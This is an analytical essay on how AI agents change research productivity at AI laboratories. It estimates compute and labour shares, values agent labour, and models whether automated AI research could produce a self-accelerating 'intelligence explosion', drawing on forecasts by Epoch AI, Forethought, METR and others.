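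Even code is an input to research. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its available compute had also grown. The ixbt article reports a measure closer to results, OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. On that index, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17 percent faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Agents' running time rose elevenfold during the period of faster improvement. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different versions of the index, and most of the growth in agent use came too late to have much effect on models already released.

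One reason for the gap is that agents are good at only some parts of the work. OpenAI estimates that by October agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs, but only 25 percent of attempts to write code for inference and serving. Staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, so the rise in the success rate may not accurately measure how much the models improved.

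Tests outside OpenAI support the same conclusion. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

When agents speed up some steps of research, the steps they do badly limit the overall speedup, an effect known as Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55 percent as long as before, so the researcher works only 1.8 times as fast. At Anthropic, human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

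Specialists at OpenAI told the company that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mainly from people. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, while some in pretraining said they had developed solutions with AI agents.

### Putting a price on AI labour

An analyst can value AI labour at its cost to the laboratory, its price to customers, or the pay of the people it replaces. For one OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents in October 2026, the highest of these values is more than a hundred times the lowest.

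| Method | Value per researcher per day |
|---|---|
| Cost to the laboratory, at 15 percent of list price | $360 |
| List price | $2,400 |
| Human pay, based on what staff would give up to keep agents | $3,100 to $5,100 |
| Human pay, counting every agent-workday as a researcher's workday | $44,000 |

The first row uses Anthropic's ratio of serving costs to revenue because OpenAI has not published one for this use. The last two rows use an assumed cost of $7,700 per researcher per working day, based on the earlier estimates of OpenAI's average pay in 2025, including stock.

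The $44,000 is far too high because it is based on equating eight hours of a running agent with eight hours of a researcher's work. Agents fail at many tasks, and people have to check the results. Laboratories also give agents jobs that they would never have paid a person to do.

The third row uses OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff. The median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. A team of ten would then do as well with six people and agents as with ten people and no agents, so the agents do the work of four people. That is 0.67 of a researcher for each person who remains, or 0.4 if the six need as much agent time as the original ten.

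In a separate question, the median respondent would have given up 30 percent of the team's compute. The two answers together provide a rough estimate of compute's weight in research effort. With fixed weights, losing 40 percent of researchers multiplies effort by 0.6^(1 − s), and losing 30 percent of compute multiplies it by 0.7^s. If both losses are as bad as losing the agents, they must be equal:

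0.6^(1 − s) = 0.7^s, so s = ln 0.6 / (ln 0.6 + ln 0.7) ≈ 0.59

This is very close to the share of about 0.6 estimated from OpenAI's 2024 spending without final training runs. It also implies that agents raise research effort by about 23 percent. The agreement may be luck, because the calculation combines two medians and treats staff opinions as measurements. Such surveys are hard to trust. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, cites METR's own research on how difficult it is to get calibrated answers from them.

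Market prices for human work offer a way to value AI's work without relying on opinions. In a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic estimated the value of each task by comparing it with freelance job postings. The typical task's estimated value rose by about 25 percent in seven months. But freelance rates overstate the value of tasks that users would have skipped if a person had to do them.

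Customer prices pose a different problem because customers pay very different amounts. The creator of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, ran up a $1.3 million OpenAI bill in one month, while OpenAI lets OpenClaw's users run agents on a $23 monthly subscription, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*.

For calculating R, cost is usually the right choice, because the accounts also record experiments at cost. Mixing the two methods gives badly wrong answers. In the example with 700 for experiments, 100 for agents and 200 for people, valuing only the agents at customer prices would raise their value from 100 to 667 and lower the ratio of experiments to labour from 2.3 to 0.8. A laboratory that is turning customers away might reasonably value its chips at the sales it loses, but it would then have to value experiments the same way,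 which would raise the ratio to 5.4.

Even cost can be a misleading measure if researchers do not have to pay for agents out of a budget. They may then use agents for tasks worth less than the compute, so a dollar spent on agents adds less research than a dollar spent on experiments.

Cost is also a poor measure of how much work agents do, because AI gets cheaper so quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a laboratory that doubled its spending on agents over a year could buy about 26 times as much work of the same quality. Researchers tend to want the newest model, so part of the gain goes to better work rather than more of it. To estimate how much labour AI adds to research, a forecaster therefore needs the work's value in human pay, even though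 that is the hardest measure to estimate.

At cost, agents are probably still a small part of OpenAI's research compute. Average use is higher than the median because a few people use agents so heavily. With half of researchers using more than $2,400 a day and a tenth using more than $23,000, the average must be at least $3,300. If use follows a lognormal distribution, as such uneven data often does, the average is about $11,000. If OpenAI employs 3,000 people in research and spends half of its planned $50 billion of compute for 2026 on research, a year of agent use at October's rate would cost between $0.4 billion and $1.2 billion, or 1.5 to 5 percent of research compute.

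If the 3,000 researchers were paid $5.8 billion in total, R in the accounts would be 4.3. Counting spending on agents as labour instead of compute would already reduce it to between 3.4 and 4.0. If that spending doubled three more times while total research compute and pay stayed the same, R in the accounts would still be 4.3, but the ratio of other research compute to all labour, including agents, would be between 1.0 and 2.5.

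## What the split implies if AI takes over research

If AI systems could do everything AI researchers do, a laboratory might have ten or even a thousand times as much research labour as today, while new chips for experiments would take longer to arrive. How much research would speed up depends on the compute share, s, and the elasticity of substitution, σ. Company accounts narrow s to a useful range, but published estimates of σ contradict each other.

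### More labour on the same chips

The CES function gives the speed-up in a few steps. Raising both sides to the power ρ turns today's research effort into the sum of a compute term and a labour term:

F^ρ = γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ

The compute term's fraction of this sum equals the elasticity of effort with respect to compute. If a laboratory minimises its costs, that elasticity equals the compute share, s, so the labour term's fraction is 1 − s.

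Now multiply labour by m and leave compute alone. The labour term changes by a factor of m^ρ and the compute term stays the same. The new effort, as a multiple of the old, is:

speed-up = [s + (1 − s) × m^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant γ, which nobody can observe, has dropped out. The formula needs only σ and the share of spending.

- If σ = 1, the formula becomes m^(1 − s). Ten times the labour with s = 0.5 gives 10^0.5, or 3.2 times the effort.
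- If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so m^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Only s remains in the brackets, and effort approaches a ceiling of s^(1/ρ), which is the same as s^(σ/(σ − 1)).
- If σ is above 1, m^ρ grows without limit, and so does effort.

With σ = 0.7 and s = 0.5, for example, ρ is −0.43. With ten times the labour, m^ρ is 0.37, so the brackets contain 0.5 + 0.19 = 0.69. Raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −2.33, gives 2.4. With unlimited labour, the brackets contain 0.5, and the result is 5.0.

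| σ | Labour | Speed-up if s = 0.5 | If s = 0.7 | If s = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 times | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 times | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | Unlimited (ceiling) | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 times | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 32 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 10 times | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1,000 times | 266 | 104 | 31 |

The compute share, s, matters about as much as σ if labour increases tenfold, but far less if it increases a thousandfold. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending suggests s is between 0.5 and 0.77, but 0.85 would be about right for a laboratory that is short of chips and would pay double the market price for more.

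Research in general depends much less on equipment than AI research does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models technological progress as a whole and gives labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of American research and development spending. With σ = 1, ten times the labour would then produce five times the research effort, compared with 2.5 times at an AI laboratory where s is 0.6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out experiments, which in effect sets s to zero, so ten times the labour would produce ten times the effort.

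Diminishing returns, which λ represents, are one reason the actual speed-up would be smaller than the table suggests. If λ is 0.5, 3.2 times as much effort makes algorithms improve only 1.8 times as fast.

AI agents that do research also need chips to run on. Suppose a laboratory with s = 0.6 has a fixed amount of research compute and moves 40 percent of it from experiments to agents, which is the best division under σ = 1 once AI does all the thinking. Cutting experiment compute to 60 percent of its former level multiplies research effort by 0.6^0.6, or 0.74. Ten times the labour then raises effort 1.85-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

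### When progress feeds on itself

The table describes a single jump in labour, but AI researchers could also add to their own numbers. Better algorithms make them cheaper to run, so a laboratory can run more of them on the same chips, and they can then find still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu work out when this loop would make progress faster and faster with no new hardware. After AI systems become able to replace researchers completely, labour in their model is:

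L = H + A × K_inf / c

H is the number of human researchers, and A is the efficiency of the laboratory's algorithms. K_inf is the compute that runs AI researchers, and c is the effective compute each AI researcher needs. Once AI researchers greatly outnumber human researchers, doubling A roughly doubles L.

Algorithms improve at the rate dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ, as before, where φ reflects the effect of past discoveries on new ones and λ the difficulty of doing research in parallel. The conditions for explosive growth, in which A would become infinite in a finite time if the equation held forever, are:

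| σ | Condition | What happens to research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | It reaches a ceiling, so only past discoveries can speed up progress |
| 1 | φ + (1 − s)λ > 1 | It grows with A, but less than proportionally |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | It eventually grows in proportion to A, because labour can replace compute |

The middle row follows from the fixed weights. If labour doubles whenever A doubles, effort grows as A^(1 − s), so the right-hand side of the equation grows as A^(φ + (1 − s)λ). An exponent of 1 means a constant percentage growth rate, and a larger exponent means the rate keeps rising. With φ and λ both 0.5 and s = 0.6, the exponent is 0.7, so the percentage growth rate halves every time efficiency rises tenfold.

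Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI's help. They therefore conclude that a software-only explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 but not if it is below 1.

The conditions can also be stated in terms of the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), which can be estimated from the growth of efficiency and effort. If σ = 1, the return must exceed 1/(1 − s), which is 2 at s = 0.5 and 4 at s = 0.75. Among the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, only Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year is high enough, and only at s = 0.5, where it gives a return of 2.4. At s = 0.75 it gives 1.96, about half the required 4. If σ is above 1, the return only has to exceed 1, and even progress of 3.5-fold a year would be enough at either share.

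These are long-run conditions. Even if σ is below 1, progress can accelerate for a while, because compute's weight starts at s and rises only as labour becomes abundant. Under the most favourable of those estimates, with s = 0.5 and a return of 2.4, acceleration continues until compute's weight reaches 0.58. That happens after AI labour has grown 2.2-fold if σ = 0.7, about 5-fold if σ = 0.83, and about 600-fold if σ = 0.95. A small difference in σ just below 1 can therefore determine whether the acceleration is barely noticeable or transforms the field.

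### Would a lack of compute stop the acceleration?

Epoch AI argued that compute would probably limit an acceleration driven by software. In the passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI reasoned that if compute and labour are complements, such an acceleration can last only until compute becomes the bottleneck. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.7, the value for manufacturing, it said the process would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency".

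Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, was not sure how Epoch AI arrived at that limit. It may have come from a calculation like the one above, where with σ = 0.7 the acceleration ended after AI labour grew 2.2-fold. The intuition behind the argument is that researchers can eliminate wasted experiments only once, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

Davidson rejects the manufacturing figure because he thinks the ceiling it implies is implausibly low. With equal weights, he calculates a ceiling of about sixfold, or 5.0 without his rounding. He also gives several reasons to expect AI research to get around the limit.

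- AI researchers might be smarter and faster than people, as well as more numerous. Eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times.
- A laboratory needs only one route to better AI that uses little compute. It might improve the tools around a model, design better experiments, or have models generate their own training data.
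- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips does not.

The survey answer is higher than the ceiling based on manufacturing data for unlimited labour of today's quality. But it is a guess by eight people, and the usual estimates of σ don't measure the effect of better workers.

The argument about alternative routes is weaker than it looks, because a route that uses little compute may yield only limited progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a chip already does useful work half of the time, better code can at most double its output. They also show how the gains from progress in one area can be limited by the others. If training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by only about half.

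Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent. By this he means at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. He expects the exact value of σ within his range of 0.83 to 1 to matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But with his equal weights, the gap is already large at a thousandfold increase in labour, which gives a speed-up of 10 at σ = 0.83 and 32 at σ = 1. With s = 0.6 and σ = 0.83, the speed-up can't exceed 13 however much labour grows.

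Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, give about even odds that progress would keep accelerating through software alone after full automation. They set aside obstacles such as regulation, and such acceleration need not produce a 100,000-fold gain in a year. They cite an estimate that doubling cognitive labour produces 1.2 doublings of software quality, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Because this figure refers to labour alone, it only has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. If s is 0.6 and σ is 1, an estimate of 1.2 implies a return of 3 on compute and labour together. This is higher than any of the returns calculated earlier, partly because the 1.2 also includes improvements other than compute efficiency.

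### The historical objection to complements

A reader of Davidson's essay argued that history rules out compute and labour being strong complements. The reader estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude (powers of ten) in 13 years, while human labour at the frontier had grown by only three or four. If the two inputs were hard to substitute for each other, one of them should have become a severe bottleneck. Companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper.

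Suppose σ is 0.7, γ never changed, and s is 0.6 today. If compute per researcher has risen by 4.5 orders of magnitude, the spending ratio R should have fallen about 85-fold, which means compute would have taken more than 99 percent of research spending at the start. But the oldest accounts of OpenAI and DeepMind show that both spent less on compute than on people, and R has risen since. σ could still be 0.7 if methods changed in ways that made compute far more useful, but that would require an enormous shift in γ.

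Davidson found the objection convincing against a simple CES function of compute and labour, but much weaker if the real input is experiments close in size to the largest models. Laboratories enlarged their biggest training runs along with their total compute, so the number of such experiments may even have fallen slightly. This version also explains why compute budgets had to rise, since a company needs more chips every year to keep running the same number of large experiments.

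The reader also made an argument that applies to both versions. If a company had OpenAI's chips, but its staff thought ten times as slowly and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one, it would probably progress far more slowly, perhaps at a tenth of the speed. It would be a strange coincidence if extra speed and skill stopped helping at exactly the level that people have reached.

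Davidson thought this was probably the best argument against the experiments version. A defender could answer that the slow company would have idle chips, whereas real researchers keep asking for more chips.

The reader also suggested that more compute might always speed up research, while extra labour could multiply the speed by at most some fixed factor, however many chips there were. This would fit the history and still limit what AI researchers could achieve. Oddly, though, it would also mean that if a laboratory kept expanding compute and labour together, further labour would eventually be worthless.

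### If better algorithms also save experiment compute

An alternative to the CES function focuses on how discoveries change the value of a laboratory's inputs over time. The CES function describes how compute and labour combine at one moment, so even a correct σ does not determine whether the loop accelerates. A simple version of the alternative is:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × [(A^u × K)^s × (A^v × L)^(1 − s)]^λ

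Here K and L are the physical quantities of compute and AI labour, both of which stay fixed. The exponent u measures how much better algorithms get out of each unit of experiment compute, and v how much more work they get out of the AI researchers. Collecting the powers of A gives the condition for acceleration:

φ + λ × [u × s + v × (1 − s)] > 1

If u is 0 and v is 1, this is Whitfill and Wu's condition for σ = 1. If both are 1, it becomes φ + λ > 1, and the compute share drops out. In that case σ does not matter either, because discoveries multiply both inputs by the same amount, so neither becomes scarce relative to the other.

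The dispute therefore depends heavily on u. Davidson's argument that experiments will need less compute amounts to the claim that u is close to 1. Whitfill and Wu in effect assume that u is 0 in their experiments version, because experiments have to scale up with the more capable models that better algorithms make possible.

Even an intermediate value of u would make a large difference. With s = 0.6 and v = 1, the return to research has to exceed 2.5 if u is 0, 1.4 if u is 0.5, and 1 if u is 1. Nobody has measured u, but laboratories could estimate it by checking whether small experiments remain as informative when their largest models grow.

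The alternative also depends on how easily compute and labour substitute for each other, because its constant exponents assume a σ of 1 at any given moment. If σ is below 1 and u is smaller than v, compute could still become a bottleneck, because effective labour would grow faster than effective compute.

### What AI's recent effect on research implies

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production function. They ask how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable, and test whether each gain is large enough to produce another of at least the same size:

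return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A one percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. With their return to research of 1, the condition holds if one extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

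To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, productivity rose about 9 percent per point. That is below the threshold, even using the survey figure, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

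The 15 percent threshold depends on the speed of algorithmic progress. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the return to research is between 1.96 and 2.4, and the threshold falls to between 6 and 8 percent. Anthropic would then be above the threshold, based on the survey figure.

However, making people four times as productive raises research effort less than fourfold, because the number of experiments does not also quadruple. With fixed weights and s = 0.6, effort would rise by a factor of 4^0.4, or 1.74. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a similar figure for the speedup in AI progress, 1.75-fold. Spread over 16 points, that gain is only 3.5 percent per point.

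Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that the true gain in labour productivity was about 1.55-fold, not fourfold. Effort would then have risen by 19 percent in total, or 1.1 percent per point. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase, but even if all 19 percent had come in the last five, the effect would have been 3.5 percent per point.

Research budgets provide another way to estimate the response of effort to capability. Cunningham and colleagues show that this response equals the share of research spending that goes to AI labour, multiplied by a factor for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. They put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3, based on a 2023 study. To reach the 15 percent threshold, AI labour would have to make up about half of research spending if the factor is 0.3, and all of it if the factor is 0.15.

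OpenAI's use of agents in October 2026 cost roughly 1 to 4 percent of its research budget, by the earlier estimate. That implies a response of 0.2 to 1.2 percent per point, in line with the figure based on Redwood Research's guess. The agents' share of the budget could rise quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

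But experiments limit how far this share can grow. With σ = 1 and s = 0.6, AI labour would receive 40 percent of the budget even if it replaced every researcher. The response would then be 6 to 12 percent per point, below 15 percent. Under these assumptions, full automation would speed up research without making it accelerate by itself. A higher return to research, or a σ above 1, could reverse that conclusion.

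Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out an acceleration soon, because AI has clearly become more useful to researchers. In a note on the paper for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming. The paper cites a 2025 survey in which experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave 8 percent.

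### Forecasts in which compute keeps growing

Compute would grow while AI took over research, because more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' extended model, this loop can sustain an acceleration even when better algorithms alone cannot. AI could also design better chips and eventually build them. Davidson and colleagues raise their odds of acceleration from about 50 percent for software alone to 75 percent with better chip designs and 90 percent with automated production.

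Training a new model takes about three months, while putting a better chip design into mass production takes many months and building new chip factories takes years. A shortage of experiment compute could therefore hold back research for a year or more, even if better chips and new factories eventually ended it.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes growth in compute and directly uses the split between compute and labour. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, gives labour a weight between 0.12 and 0.35, which leaves 0.65 to 0.88 for compute. These weights are educated guesses rather than estimates from company accounts, and compute weights above 0.77 are higher than OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending suggests. Kwa sets σ to 1 because he expects the ratio of effective labour to compute to change only 10- to 100-fold during the forecast.

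People in the model do only the tasks that AI cannot yet do, so if AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. Kwa assumes that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026 and rises as AI becomes more capable, without ever reaching 1. In the model, human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10 percent a year, while compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

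The model's median forecast is that AI will be able to do 99 percent of AI research and development in late 2032. Kwa found that changing labour's weight moves this date only modestly. Compute and labour both grow quickly in the model, so progress remains fast whichever has more weight. The date depends much more on how quickly ideas become harder to find and how much more capable AI has to become to automate the remaining tasks.

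Uncertainty about the split can have little effect on a forecast of when AI takes over research, but it matters much more to a forecast of what happens next. At 99 percent automation, labour is 100 times as productive. If the two exponents add up to 0.9, the middle of Kwa's range, this speeds up research by a factor of 1.6 when labour's weight is 0.12 and 4.3 when it is 0.35.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both periods, from the full automation of coding to AI far better than people at almost every mental task. Its central value of σ is about 0.87, and its range includes 1. The forecasters based the weights on guesses about how research would respond to large changes in its inputs, such as a tenfold cut in experiment compute, rather than on company budgets.

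They also estimated how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour and today's amount of compute. Their 90 percent interval for this ceiling runs from 2 to 201 times today's speed. At the central value of σ, the lower limit corresponds to a compute weight of 0.90 and the upper limit to 0.44.

The date of full coding automation in this model depends most on how the length of tasks that AI can complete grows. METR reports that changing one parameter describing this growth could move the date from 2028 to 2049. A pessimistic value for the ceiling on research speed, or for the effect of losing experiment compute, can extend the time from automated coding to superintelligence beyond six and a half years.
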